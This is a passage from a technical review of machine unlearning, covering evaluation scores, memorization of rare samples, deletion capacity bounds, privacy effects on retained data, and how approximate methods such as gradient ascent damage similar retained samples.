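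Different scores can rank the same deletions differently. On CIFAR-10, top-k union has the higher plain average of the share of unwanted predictions changed and the share of wanted predictions kept, at 0.639 against 0.605 for nearest neighbours. But nearest neighbours has the higher H, at 0.639 against 0.585, even though it deleted more than three times as many images and lost ten times as much accuracy.

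A high H doesn't even guarantee that much training data is left. One of the data sets, Wine Quality, lists chemical measurements and a quality score for each wine. In the test where the unwanted and wanted examples came from separate groups of scores, top-k union had the highest H, 0.927, after deleting 5,194 samples. The full data set has 6,497 wines. If four fifths of them were used for training, that is about 5,198, so the rule appears to have deleted nearly the entire training set. Some quality scores are much more common than others, so a model that gives almost every wine the same score can still look fairly accurate.

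The ranking of the rules also depends on the impact estimates. In *Trustworthy AI Through Principled Advances in Machine Unlearning*, D'Angelo (2025) repeated the one-class test on CIFAR-10 with influence functions instead of representer points. H stayed below 0.7 for every rule, whereas the program had reached 0.952 with representer points. Nearest neighbours, which uses no impact estimates, now scored higher than the program, though it deleted more images.

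### A changed prediction is not proof of removal

D'Angelo and colleagues count an unwanted example as unlearned when its label changes. In the voting example, this test is wrong in both directions. After six deletions, no image of the woman remains, but p does not count as unlearned because its label is still "market". If the company instead deletes p, three of its copies and all 14 ordinary market pictures, three station pictures outvote the two remaining copies and the label changes. The test then counts p as unlearned, even though the two remaining copies still show the woman and her stall.

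Real networks also label many of the deleted images correctly after a complete deletion, as Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports the same for Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, where a retrained network still labelled 58.5% of the deleted images correctly.

High test accuracy is poor evidence that a deletion worked. In *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026), the best version of one approximate method kept test accuracy at 94.53%, slightly above that of a retrained model. But the model still labelled 100% of the forget set correctly, and a membership inference attack could distinguish forgotten samples slightly better than chance.

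Checking whether the label changes is a more suitable test when the request concerns a behaviour, such as a classifier's ability to recognise a certain kind of object. Such a request is closer to what Triantafillou and colleagues call "unlearning" than to what they call "untraining". For a private photograph, the owner would also need to test whether someone can recover the picture.

### Removing one, three or five people

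A smaller experiment got its best result from a deletion of intermediate size. In *Not Every Subject Should Stay*, Vedernikov (2026) studied engagement recognition, in which a model judges from video how attentive a person is. The labels are subjective, and clips of the same person often share the same problems, so Vedernikov tried to improve the model by removing every clip of certain people from the training data.

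He ranked the people by the model's average loss on their clips and removed the top one, three or five. For each group, he retrained the model from scratch and also tried an approximate method that adjusts only the last layers. This method raises the loss on the removed people's clips while keeping the model's answers on the other clips nearly unchanged. The table shows accuracy on clips of people who were not in the training data.

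| People removed | EngageNet, retrained | EngageNet, approximate | DAiSEE, retrained | DAiSEE, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.91% | 68.91% | 64.74% | 64.74% |
| 1 | 69.93% | 69.75% | 65.53% | 65.30% |
| 3 | 70.68% | 70.49% | 66.20% | 66.09% |
| 5 | 70.40% | 70.12% | 65.98% | 65.86% |

Removing three people gave the highest accuracy on both data sets. The approximate method's loss on the removed people's clips kept rising as the group grew, so stronger forgetting did not always improve accuracy. Vedernikov suggests that the first few people's clips mostly harmed training, while the next two people's clips also added useful variety.

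The evidence that accuracy peaks when three people are removed is weak. On EngageNet, he measured accuracy on 1,071 clips, and the difference between removing three people and removing five is only about three clips. He gives no figures for the variation between training runs. Even if the number of people made no difference, the middle of the three sizes would give the best accuracy on both data sets about one time in nine.

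The experiment also selected samples in nearly the opposite way to a similarity search. It removed people whose clips the model fitted badly, which is why accuracy could improve. A model usually fits near-copies of a photograph well, so deleting them is unlikely to correct errors. The result supports testing several deletion sizes, but it gives no reason to expect that deleting three similar samples per target would work best.

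### Larger deletions with approximate methods

An approximate method's distance from the retrained model can also change with the size of the deletion. In Vedernikov's study, the method stayed close to the retrained model at all three sizes, achieving between 71% and 93% of the accuracy gain from retraining with about a quarter of the computation. But even the largest deletion, five people, removed only about 6% of the people in EngageNet's training set.

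In *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025), the gap between the approximate model and a retrained one grew with the deletion. The method, which works without access to the original training data, nearly matched retraining after removing a random 5% of CIFAR-10. At 15%, the retrained model had a test accuracy of 73% and the approximate one 59%. A membership inference attack scored 55.8% against the approximate model and 50% against the retrained one, so the larger deletion also left more evidence of the deleted images.

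Larger deletions affected another method much less. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that test accuracy fell only from 80.80% to 79.92% as the forgotten share grew from zero to 40%, and that the average difference from retraining stayed below 3% even at the largest size. The two experiments used different methods and models, so they do not show at what share approximate unlearning generally fails. A developer who expands a forget set would need to retest the method at the new size.

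## Why can a retrained model get worse when more is removed?

Retraining from scratch adds no errors of its own, so if a retrained model gets worse as the forget set grows, the missing data is the cause, and a better unlearning method would not prevent it. The retained samples may no longer cover everything the model has to recognise. Some retained samples may also become easier to identify as training data, which harms people who never asked for a deletion.

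### Rare kinds of sample

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why losing a few samples can matter. It treats data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as gondolas and container ships within a class of boats. A few subpopulations are common, and the rest form a "long tail" of rare ones. A model cannot classify a subpopulation accurately unless it has trained on at least one sample from it.

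When a training set contains only one picture of some kind, the training algorithm cannot determine whether memorizing it will help. The picture may show a rare kind that will come up again, show one so rare that it never will, or have the wrong label. Memorizing all such pictures is the only way to keep the useful ones. Feldman proved that a model must memorize them to get close to the best possible accuracy on long-tailed data.

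Suppose a training set has 50,000 pictures, and 1,000 rare kinds each make up one picture in 50,000. By chance, about 368 of these kinds will have exactly one training picture. Deleting those 368 pictures removes 0.7% of the data. If the retrained model then misclassifies every picture of those kinds, it loses 0.7 points of test accuracy. Deleting 368 of several thousand ordinary cat pictures would barely lower accuracy.

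Deleting similar samples can remove every example of a rare kind. If the target is one of only three training pictures of its kind, and the other two are its nearest neighbours, deleting all three leaves none. Deleting the ten nearest neighbours instead of two also removes eight pictures of other kinds, which may be rare too.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Each network trained on a random 70% of the images, so they could use the same networks to compute a memorization score for every image.

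About 32% of the ImageNet training images scored 0.3 or more. Networks retrained without them lost about 3.4 points of test accuracy, compared with 2.6 points when the same number of images was removed at random. The difference is modest, probably in part because the high-scoring images include mislabelled ones, whose removal does not harm a network.

On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang looked for single training images that greatly improved the network's accuracy on a particular test image. They kept pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images. For 774 of those test images, only one training image had such a large effect.

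They then removed all the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the data, and retrained 100 times. Average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. It fell from 72.14% to 45.38% on the 888 test images and barely changed on the other 9,112.

The experiment probably overstates the damage on new images, because Feldman and Zhang used the same test images to choose what to remove and to measure the damage. Some of the pairs are near-duplicates or photographs from the same series because of how CIFAR-100 was put together. These pairs account for nearly all the influences above 40 points, but more than 80% of the influences were smaller. Most of the pairs with smaller influences showed visually similar things in unrelated photographs, as the theory predicts.

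It is less certain how widely the theory applies. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that memorizing can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how well the theoretical settings match typical data sets. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare samples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. If so, a deletion could worsen predictions on inputs that do not closely resemble any single deleted sample.

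### Deleting the same number at random

Comparing with random deletion shows how much of a loss comes simply from having less data. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each with a random 30% of the images missing. Their average accuracy was 72.3%, about 3.8 points below that of networks trained on everything. Those networks were missing 15,000 images, whereas removing at most 1,015 chosen images lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Per image, the chosen removals therefore lowered accuracy about ten times as much as the random ones.

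Random deletion thins out a group of similar images but seldom removes the whole group. Deleting 40% of a data set at random removes all ten members of a given group only about once in 10,000 times (0.4¹⁰). Smaller groups disappear more often, about 6% of the time for a group of three. Deleting the images found by a similarity search can remove the group of ten with just ten deletions.

In *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning*, test accuracy fell only from 80.80% to 79.92% as the forgotten share of CIFAR-10 rose to 40%. The forgotten samples were random, so this result gives no reason to expect an equally small loss from deleting 40% of the data as whole classes or neighbourhoods. All the figures for deletions of 5% to 40% are for the paper's own approximate method, not for retraining. The retrained model in its main comparison scored 80.61% after a 10% deletion. The 2.7-point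 gap at 40% is between the method's accuracy on the forget set and on the test set, so it does not measure distance from a retrained model.

Measuring from the original model's 80.80% also makes the fall look smaller, because that model did not get the extra training on retained data that the method includes. With that training, accuracy was 82.24% after a 5% deletion, and it fell by 2.3 points between the 5% and 40% deletions.

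The networks in that experiment had learned many useful features from ImageNet before they saw any CIFAR-10 images. Another of Feldman and Zhang's tests suggests how much such earlier training can matter. They took a network trained on all of CIFAR-100, froze its internal layers, and retrained only the last layer on random 70% subsets. Accuracy was 75.8%, almost the same as with all the data, whereas networks trained from scratch on such subsets scored 72.3%. The frozen layers had already learned from the images that were supposed to be missing. A developer who estimates the accuracy lost to a deletion by retraining only the last layer would therefore miss nearly all of the loss.

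### Why single scores underestimate a joint deletion

Deleting a group often has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of deleting each member alone. The market photograph p and its cropped copy were one example, and *Shapley values for cluster importance* (2020) notes that duplicates have this effect in many models. This can also happen gradually with pictures that support one another.

Suppose that a model has a single parameter w, which is its output for one rare kind of picture. The training data has m pictures of this kind, the correct output for each is 1, and a penalty pulls w towards zero. Training minimises

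½[m(w − 1)² + w²],

which gives w = m/(m + 1). With four pictures, the output is 0.80.

| Pictures left | Output | Fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | – |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Removing each picture on its own lowers the output by 0.05. Adding up the four results predicts a fall of 0.20, but removing all four pictures lowers the output by 0.80.

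An influence function does slightly worse. The Hessian here is m + 1 = 5 and the gradient for each picture has size 0.2, so the estimate is 0.2/5 = 0.04 per picture, or 0.16 in total. The formula keeps the Hessian fixed at 5, but each removal lowers it, so the next removal has a larger effect.

Real models show the same tendency. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) compares the predicted and actual effects of removing each of 1,700 groups per data set. The groups contained between 0.25% and 25% of the training samples, and in many of them the samples had something in common, such as a shared feature. The summed influence of a group usually underestimated its actual effect, except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the test loss. But the predicted and actual effects were correlated, so the sums are more useful for ranking possible deletions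 than for predicting how much damage each would do.

*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) appears to contradict this because it proves that the average effect of deleting a group equals the sum of the individual influences plus a residual term. That average is taken over random training sets, many of which contain only one of two duplicates, whereas a company deletes samples from one particular training set that contains both.

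Newer estimates are designed to include the interactions. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a quadratic term to the usual linear one. Such corrections may still fall short when a deletion removes everything that supports a prediction. In the four-picture example, extending the influence estimate to second order raises the predicted fall from 0.16 to 0.29, still far below 0.80. A developer who wants to know how much deleting a whole neighbourhood would damage the model therefore needs to run a test that removes all of it and retrains.

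### Deletion capacity

Theorists have also asked how many samples a model can lose in the worst case. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, define the deletion capacity of a pair of training and unlearning methods. It is the largest m for which

E[max R(w_F)] − R* ≤ 0.01,

where the maximum covers every forget set F of at most m samples. Here w_F is the model after unlearning F, R is its average loss on new data, and R* is the lowest average loss any model of that type can reach. The expectation averages over random training sets and any randomness in the methods.

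One of their examples is simple enough to solve by hand. The training data consists of n coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and the model is a single number, the average of the flips. The loss on a new flip z is (w − z)², so the best possible model is ½ and the extra loss of any other model is (w − ½)². If about half of the flips are 1s and all m deletions are 1s, the retrained average is too low by

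m / [2(n − m)].

The extra loss reaches 0.01 when this error is 0.1, which happens at m = n/6. With 50,000 flips, about 8,300 can be removed before the extra loss reaches that level.

If the deletions are random instead, the remaining flips are still a fair sample, and the expected extra loss is 1/[4(n − m)]. This stays within 0.01 as long as at least 25 flips remain, so we can delete 49,975 of the 50,000. The capacity therefore ranges from a sixth of the data to almost all of it, depending on which samples are in the forget set. A set of similar samples is closer to the first case, because similar samples tend to push a model in the same direction.

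Sekhari and colleagues prove that such a limit is unavoidable for some learning problems. For these problems, no unlearning method, including perfect retraining, can have a capacity above cn, where c is a constant below 1, even with access to all the retained data.

They also give a method with a guaranteed capacity. It estimates how the best parameters shift when the samples go, using the Hessian, and then adds random noise to hide the remaining difference from a retrained model. The guarantee requires the loss to be convex, which means that it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck. The loss and its curvature must also not change too abruptly. Under these conditions, the capacity is at least

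c · n√ε / [d ln(1/δ)]^¼,

where d is the number of parameters, ε and δ are the tolerances in the definition of unlearning, and c is a constant that depends on the loss.

They compare this with differential privacy, a way of training that limits any one sample's effect on the model, so the owner can ignore up to a certain number of deletion requests. That number, the capacity, is of the order of nε/√[d ln(e^ε/δ)], ignoring logarithmic factors. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, later closed the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds for such methods.

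The table shows the values of the two formulas for n = 50,000, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The unknown constants are set to 1, so only the relative sizes are meaningful. Eleven million is about the number of parameters in a ResNet-18.

| Parameters | Sekhari and colleagues' method | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,700 deletions | 140 deletions |
| 11 million | 470 deletions | 4 deletions |

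The decline with the number of parameters comes from the noise, which retraining does not need. Without noise, the remaining part of Sekhari and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to m/n and does not depend on d. Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, improved both parts of the bound, showing that an approximate method can have a capacity of order n√α, where α is the permitted extra loss, regardless of the number of parameters. In general, no method can do better by more than a constant factor. The coin example follows the same rule, since the permitted error in w is √α.

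In *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026) proved the most recent bounds on the extra loss, and their upper and lower bounds nearly match. For large requests, the extra loss from retraining exceeds the ordinary error of learning from a limited sample. They also found that an approximate method can be far more accurate than retraining when ε is much larger than the number of parameters. Such a weak guarantee presumably lets the model keep much of what it learned from the deleted samples.

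None of these numbers applies directly to a deep network. Like influence functions, the proofs rely on a single best set of parameters. A deep network does not have one, so unlearning and retraining may arrive at different parameters. Sekhari and colleagues leave non-convex losses as an open problem. Allouah and colleagues' central theorem does not need convexity, but it requires a unique minimum.

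The definition also fits the deletion of similar samples poorly. It assumes that the training samples are independent, which copies of one photograph are not, and it limits only the average loss. If the loss counts errors, a model could go from always right to always wrong on a kind of picture that makes up 0.5% of the data, and its average loss would rise by only 0.005, half of what the definition permits.

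### Retained samples become easier to identify

In the four-picture example, deleting the first picture changes the output by 0.05, while deleting the last remaining one changes it by 0.50, ten times as much. Membership inference attacks rely on a picture's effect on the model, so the person in the last picture may lose privacy because of other people's deletions.

In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) measured this loss on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained 200,000 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images, and scored each image by how often an attack correctly guessed whether a network had trained on it. They removed the 5,000 images with the highest scores, most of them atypical or mislabelled, and repeated the procedure with the remaining 45,000.

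On CIFAR-10, the attack originally identified 1.5% of the training images at a threshold that wrongly flagged only 0.01% of non-members. It identified 0.1% of the 45,000 images that were to stay, so Carlini and colleagues expected that rate after the removal. They observed 0.6%, which made the remaining images about six times as exposed as before, although the new networks were safer on average than the old ones. Test accuracy also fell by up to two points.

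Removing 5,000 random images instead left the attack about as successful as it had been on the full data set, so the smaller training set does not explain the effect. Duplicates alone do not explain it either, because the effect remained after Carlini and colleagues first removed 5,275 duplicates from CIFAR-10. Removing the exposed images in 50 rounds of 100, with new scores after each round, gave almost the same result as removing them all at once.

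They proposed that the most unusual images had hidden slightly less unusual ones from the attack. To test this, they chose several retained images and, for each one, removed only the 25 training images whose absence had helped the attack most. The table gives the attack's average advantage, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an attack that is always right.

| Ten retained images | Advantage before | Advantage after removing 25 images |
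|---|---|---|
| Most affected by the main experiment, without duplicates | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Chosen at random | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Hardly identifiable at first | 0.02 | 0.14 |

For the first group, removing 25 images had more than half the effect of removing all 5,000, so most of the protection had come from a few particular images. Duplicates protected each other even more. For the five images that de-duplication exposed the most, removing one or two duplicates raised the advantage by an average of 0.42.

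Carlini and colleagues picked the 25 images to help the attack as much as possible, so an ordinary similarity search would probably do less harm to non-duplicates. But such a search is designed to find near-copies. Suppose the company deletes the photograph p of the woman at the market stall and all the copies made from it, but keeps a nearly identical photograph by another visitor. That photograph used to be one of several and is now the only one of its kind, so someone else's request has made that visitor easier to identify as a contributor to the training data.

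Someone who has both the old and the new model can learn more than from either alone. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested attacks on retained data after unlearning with five algorithms. The attacks succeeded more often than before unlearning, and comparing the two models improved on using a single model by up to 12%.

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that such comparisons can expose people even after perfect retraining. Its simplest example is a median. Suppose five people earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand, and a service publishes the middle salary, 40. The person who earns 60 then asks for a deletion. If the service takes the lower of the two middle values when the number of salaries is even, it now publishes 30, the salary of someone who did not ask for a deletion.

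Another of their attacks uses copies of the same value. A service counts how many times each value occurs in its data and publishes the number of values whose count leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The attacker has contributed many copies of every possible value, always a multiple of three, and wants to know whether another person contributed the value 17. The attacker asks the service to delete two copies of 17, so the attacker's remaining copies of 17 leave a remainder of 1. If the other person also contributed a 17, the total leaves a remainder of 2 and the published number goes up by one. Otherwise, the published number stays the same.

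With enough such requests, the attacker can reconstruct almost all of the other people's data, even if the service publishes only approximate counts. For a modified task, Cohen and colleagues prove that the attacker needs to control very few samples, even though a single answer to the same task could be published with strong privacy protection. These tasks are artificial, and the proofs do not show that anyone could reconstruct a neural network's training data this way, but they do show that perfect retraining is not guaranteed to protect people whose data stays. Cohen and colleagues instead propose requiring that someone who sees the first model and then makes deletion requests should learn nothing more about the retained data than the first model and the deleted samples already reveal.

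## Why do approximate methods damage similar samples that should stay?

Even perfect retraining does some harm to retained samples, because the model no longer learns from the deleted data. Approximate methods can do further damage, because a change that makes a model worse at recognising a forgotten photograph often makes it worse at recognising retained photographs that depend on the same features or parameters. Researchers call this shared dependence entanglement.

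### Ascent, preference and fine-tuning

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse. If L_F(θ) is the average loss on the forget set for a model with parameters θ, each step is

θ ← θ + η∇L_F(θ),

where η is the step size and the gradient ∇L_F points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The usual loss, −log q for a correct answer with probability q, has no upper limit, so ascent has no natural stopping point. The factor 1 − q in its gradient also grows as the model forgets, so ascent pushes hardest when there is little left to forget.

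Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a common remedy for language models. It minimises

(2/β) log[1 + rᵝ], with r = P(y | x)/P₀(y | x),

where P and P₀ are the probabilities that the changed and original models give to the unwanted answer y, and β is a constant. The first step is identical to gradient ascent. After that, NPO multiplies each step by 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ), which shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 0.1 and an answer of 20 tokens, the multiplier is down to 0.18 when each token is about a third as likely as before. NPO thus limits how far the model moves, but it pushes each sample in the same direction as ascent does.

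Fine-tuning trains the model further on the retain set only. It relies on neural networks' tendency to forget data they are no longer trained on. Many methods combine fine-tuning with gradient ascent by minimising the loss on the retain set minus a multiple of the loss on the forget set. This combination is called NegGrad+ for image classifiers and GradDiff for language models.

### The inner product of two gradients

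Let g_F be the gradient of the loss on the forget set and g_R the gradient of the loss on a retained sample. A Taylor expansion gives the retained loss after one ascent step:

L_R(θ + ηg_F) = L_R(θ) + η g_F·g_R + ½η² g_Fᵀ H_R g_F + …,

where H_R is the Hessian of the retained loss. If the step is small, the terms in η² and beyond hardly matter, so the retained loss rises by about

η g_F·g_R.

The inner product is large and positive when the two gradients are long and point in similar directions.

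Suppose a company wants a model with only two parameters to unlearn p, the photograph of the woman at the market stall. If the gradient for p is (3, 1), an invented value, then one gradient ascent step with step size 0.01 raises the loss on p by 0.01 × (3² + 1²) = 0.10.

| Retained picture | Gradient | Inner product with (3, 1) | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped copy p′ | (3, 1) | 10 | +0.10 |
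| Another market stall | (2, 1) | 7 | +0.07 |
| An unrelated picture | (−1, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| A station in similar light | (−2, 1) | −5 | −0.05 |

The model's performance drops as much on the cropped copy as on the target. It improves on the station picture, because a model that is less likely to answer "market" is more likely to answer "station".

The average loss on the retained samples can fall even as the loss rises on those similar to the forget samples. If training has reached a minimum of the loss over all the data, the gradients of all samples sum to zero, so the retained gradients sum to the exact opposite of the forget gradients. The first small step of gradient ascent on the forget samples therefore lowers the average retained loss. Someone who monitors only that average would miss the damage to the similar samples.

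The inner product that explains this damage also explains why fine-tuning often removes too little of the forget set's influence. A descent step on a retained sample lowers the loss on the forget set by η g_F·g_R, so training on the other market stall helps keep the loss on p low.

The harm can also accelerate. In a two-class classifier where only the last layer changes, the inner product of the gradients for two samples of the same class is (1 − q_F)(1 − q_R) times the inner product of their embeddings, where q_F and q_R are the probabilities the model gives to the correct labels of the forgotten and retained samples. When both probabilities are 0.99, the first two factors multiply to 0.0001. Once both have dropped to 0.5, they multiply to 0.25, so each step does 2,500 times as much harm.

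### When more forget samples mean more harm

If the company takes one step for each of several forget samples, a retained picture's loss rises by roughly η Σᵢ gᵢ·g_R. The picture of the other market stall has gradient (2, 1). Three forget samples with gradients (3, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 0) have inner products with it of 7, 6 and 6, which raise its loss by about 0.19. If the gradients are instead (3, 1), (−3, 0) and (0, −1), the inner products are 7, −6 and −1, which sum to zero, so its loss barely changes.

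If the inner products of 100 forget samples are all the same size, their total is 100 times that of a single sample when the signs match, but typically only about ten times as large when the signs are random. A similarity search tends to select samples whose gradients agree, so the samples it adds to a forget set are more likely to harm the same retained neighbours.

The total change to the model also depends on the number of steps. If a company averages the forget gradients and takes a fixed number of steps, deleting 100 samples changes the model no more than deleting ten. If it instead makes a fixed number of passes through the forget set, ten times as many samples require ten times as many steps.

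### How researchers found the effect

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, tested whether entanglement makes unlearning harder. They measured it with the score

[spread of retained embeddings + spread of forgotten embeddings] / ½[‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_F − μ‖²],

where each spread is an average squared distance from the set's own mean, μ_R and μ_F are the two means, and μ is the mean of all the training data. The score is high when the two sets overlap so much that their means nearly coincide.

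To get different scores, the researchers sorted the training images by distance from μ and took forget sets of 3,000 images from different parts of the list. On CIFAR-10, the three sets scored about 310, 1,080 and 1,610. They then compared each unlearned model with a retrained one by multiplying three numbers, one each for the forget, retain and test sets. Each number is one minus the difference between the two models' accuracy on that set, so a perfect match gives 1.

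Every method did worse on highly entangled sets than on less entangled ones. Random relabelling and SalUn, which both use wrong labels, did especially badly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a model learns to confidently assign a forgotten image to a wrong class, it also gives that wrong label to a retained image nearby in embedding space. They did not test this on the neighbours themselves, since their measure uses accuracy on the whole retain set.

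The entanglement score is also coarse. A random forget set of 3,000 images has almost the same mean as the rest of the data, so it would score above 10,000 whether or not its images have close neighbours among the retained ones.

Most methods also had more trouble with highly memorized images, but relabelling did worst on the least memorized ones. A model retrained without those images still classifies them correctly, so forcing wrong labels on them is over-forgetting. On CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues split a forget set into three groups of a thousand images, with low, medium and high memorization scores, and unlearned them one after another. This raised SalUn's result from 0.73 to 0.89, while splitting the set at random left it at 0.73. The best result, 0.97, came from leaving the least memorized group alone and using fine-tuning on the middle group and SalUn on the most memorized.

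The same applies to a photograph whose copies stay in the data, since its memorization score is also near zero. An approximate method can only do damage in this case by the retraining standard, but leaving the photograph alone achieves nothing by the recovery standard.

### Choosing which weights to reset

Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues measured the effect on similar samples using a retain-similar set, the 4,575 CIFAR-10 images closest to the 5,000 forgotten ones. They started from an existing method that resets part of the network. The method scores each weight by |θⱼgⱼ|, the size of the weight times its gradient on the forget set, and combines these into a score for each neuron. It then resets the parameters of the highest-scoring neurons, up to 30% of all parameters, to random values and trains only those parameters on the retained images.

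A weight can be important to both sets, so the researchers also computed its score on retained data. With s_f as the forget score and s_r as the retain score, they tried three rules for ranking weights:

- Difference: max(s_f − s_r, 0).
- Weighted difference: max(w·s_f − s_r, 0), with w set to 3, 5 or 7.
- Ratio: s_f/(s_r + 0.00000001).

Three invented weights show how the rules differ.

| Weight | s_f | s_r | Difference | Weighted difference, w = 3 | Ratio |
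|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.10 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 20 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.80 | 0.83 |

The difference rule excludes C, which matters more to retained images than to forgotten ones, but weighting includes it again. The ratio rule ranks B first, although B hardly matters to either set.

The results below show how many percentage points less accurate each unlearned network was than the retrained one. Negative numbers mean the unlearned network was more accurate.

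| Rule | Test set | All retained images | Forget set | Retain-similar set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget score only | 2.58 | 0.49 | 2.70 | 0.31 |
| Difference, s_r from 5,000 retained images | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Difference, s_r from all 35,000 | 1.16 | 0.20 | 1.24 | 0.11 |
| Weighted difference, six versions | 1.49 to 2.48 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 1.42 to 2.90 | 0.28 to 0.44 |
| Ratio, two versions | −1.34 to −1.16 | 0.01 to 0.02 | −3.86 to −3.74 | 0.00 to 0.02 |

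The difference rule did best overall. The ratio rule protected retained images but caused too little forgetting. Four of the six weighted versions harmed the retain-similar set more than the original method did, although Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues describe the reduction in collateral damage as consistent.

The effect on the neighbours is also tiny. A shortfall of 0.31 points is about 14 of the 4,575 images, and 0.04 points is about two. The researchers report no repeated runs, so a gap of 12 images could be chance. The effect on the nearest images was smaller than the effect on the average retained image. The researchers attribute this to the nearest images lying in crowded regions, where the network can relearn them from many similar images, whereas rare images are harder to recover.

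Another reason is the design of the experiment. The method resets weights to random values, which harms predictions on every image that depends on them, and then trains on the retained images, including all 4,575 neighbours. It never takes an ascent step. The forget set was also random, so about seven eighths of the images near any forgotten one stayed in the data. Deleting whole groups of similar samples would leave far fewer similar images to learn from.

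The repair needs nearly all the retained data. Fine-tuning on 5,000 retained images instead of 35,000 left the retain-similar set about 31 points short under both the original method and the difference rule. With 20,000 images, the shortfalls were still 7.3 and 6.0 points. The full procedure took 2 minutes 59 seconds and retraining took 4 minutes 46 seconds, a saving of just over a third.

### Distant classes first, neighbours second

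Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, found much larger damage to neighbours. They trained a ResNet-18 to predict only the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, each made up of five classes, and then made it forget aquarium fish. The other four classes in the fish category were the neighbours, and the remaining 95 classes were the distant data. A prediction counts as correct if it gives the right category, so forgetting here means no longer labelling aquarium fish as "fish".

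| Method | Aquarium fish, training images | Other fish, training images | Other fish, test images | Distant classes, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.99% | 100% | 80.00% | 85.33% |
| Retraining | 38.40% | 99.98% | 83.92% | 83.37% |
| Fine-tuning | 76.67% | 99.47% | 77.83% | 83.89% |
| Gradient ascent | 70.53% | 72.75% | 59.00% | 80.57% |
| SalUn | 3.20% | 52.27% | 34.90% | 71.78% |
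| DELETE | 0.00% | 3.57% | 2.83% | 82.09% |
| Two-stage method | 0.00% | 98.17% | 78.17% | 81.10% |

Results for DELETE, an earlier method for removing classes, show how an average can hide this damage. The model's test accuracy over all 99 retained classes was 78.9%, about six points below the original model's, but its accuracy on the other fish classes fell by 77 points.

In the first stage of their own method, Cheng and colleagues raise the forget loss L_F while keeping the loss on the distant classes, L_D, at its original value L_D⁰. They minimise

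−L_F + λ(L_D − L_D⁰) + (μ/2)(L_D − L_D⁰)².

After each step, the method adds μ(L_D − L_D⁰) to λ, so the penalty grows while the loss on the distant classes is higher than before. This stage does not account for the other fish.

The second stage repairs the other fish. An ordinary descent step on them would also help the network recognise aquarium fish again, so the researchers first remove the part of the neighbours' gradient that would change the loss on aquarium fish or on the distant classes. In the market example, the other stall's gradient is (2, 1) and the gradient for p is (3, 1). The part of (2, 1) that lies along (3, 1) is

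(7/10)(3, 1) = (2.1, 0.7),

which leaves (−0.1, 0.3). To first order, a step against this remainder does not change the loss on p, but it does lower the loss on the other stall.

The repair is slow, however. The projected step reduces the stall's loss at a rate of 0.1, which is 2% of the ordinary step's rate of 5. The cropped copy's gradient is exactly (3, 1), so the projection would remove all of it. The method can therefore separate related pictures, but it cannot protect a near-copy while forgetting the original.

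Keeping the average forget loss fixed turned out not to be enough. During the repair, some aquarium fish became easy for the network again while others became harder, so the average stayed the same but accuracy rose. Two images with losses of 5 and 5 have the same average as two with losses of 0 and 10, but in the second case the network classifies one of them correctly. Cheng and colleagues therefore also penalise changes in the whole distribution of losses, using the Wasserstein-2 distance. For two lists of N losses, each sorted from lowest to highest, it is

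W₂ = √[(1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²].

For the two pairs above, W₂ is 5.

Ablations, which repeat an experiment with one part changed, show what each component contributes:

- When the first stage protected only the distant classes, accuracy on the training images was 0% for aquarium fish and 0.1% for the other fish, so the second stage had to restore almost the entire category.
- When the first stage protected the other fish too, accuracy on aquarium fish was 7.1%, and test accuracy on the other fish was 72.8%, compared with 78.2% for the full method. (The published table has the labels of these two results reversed.)
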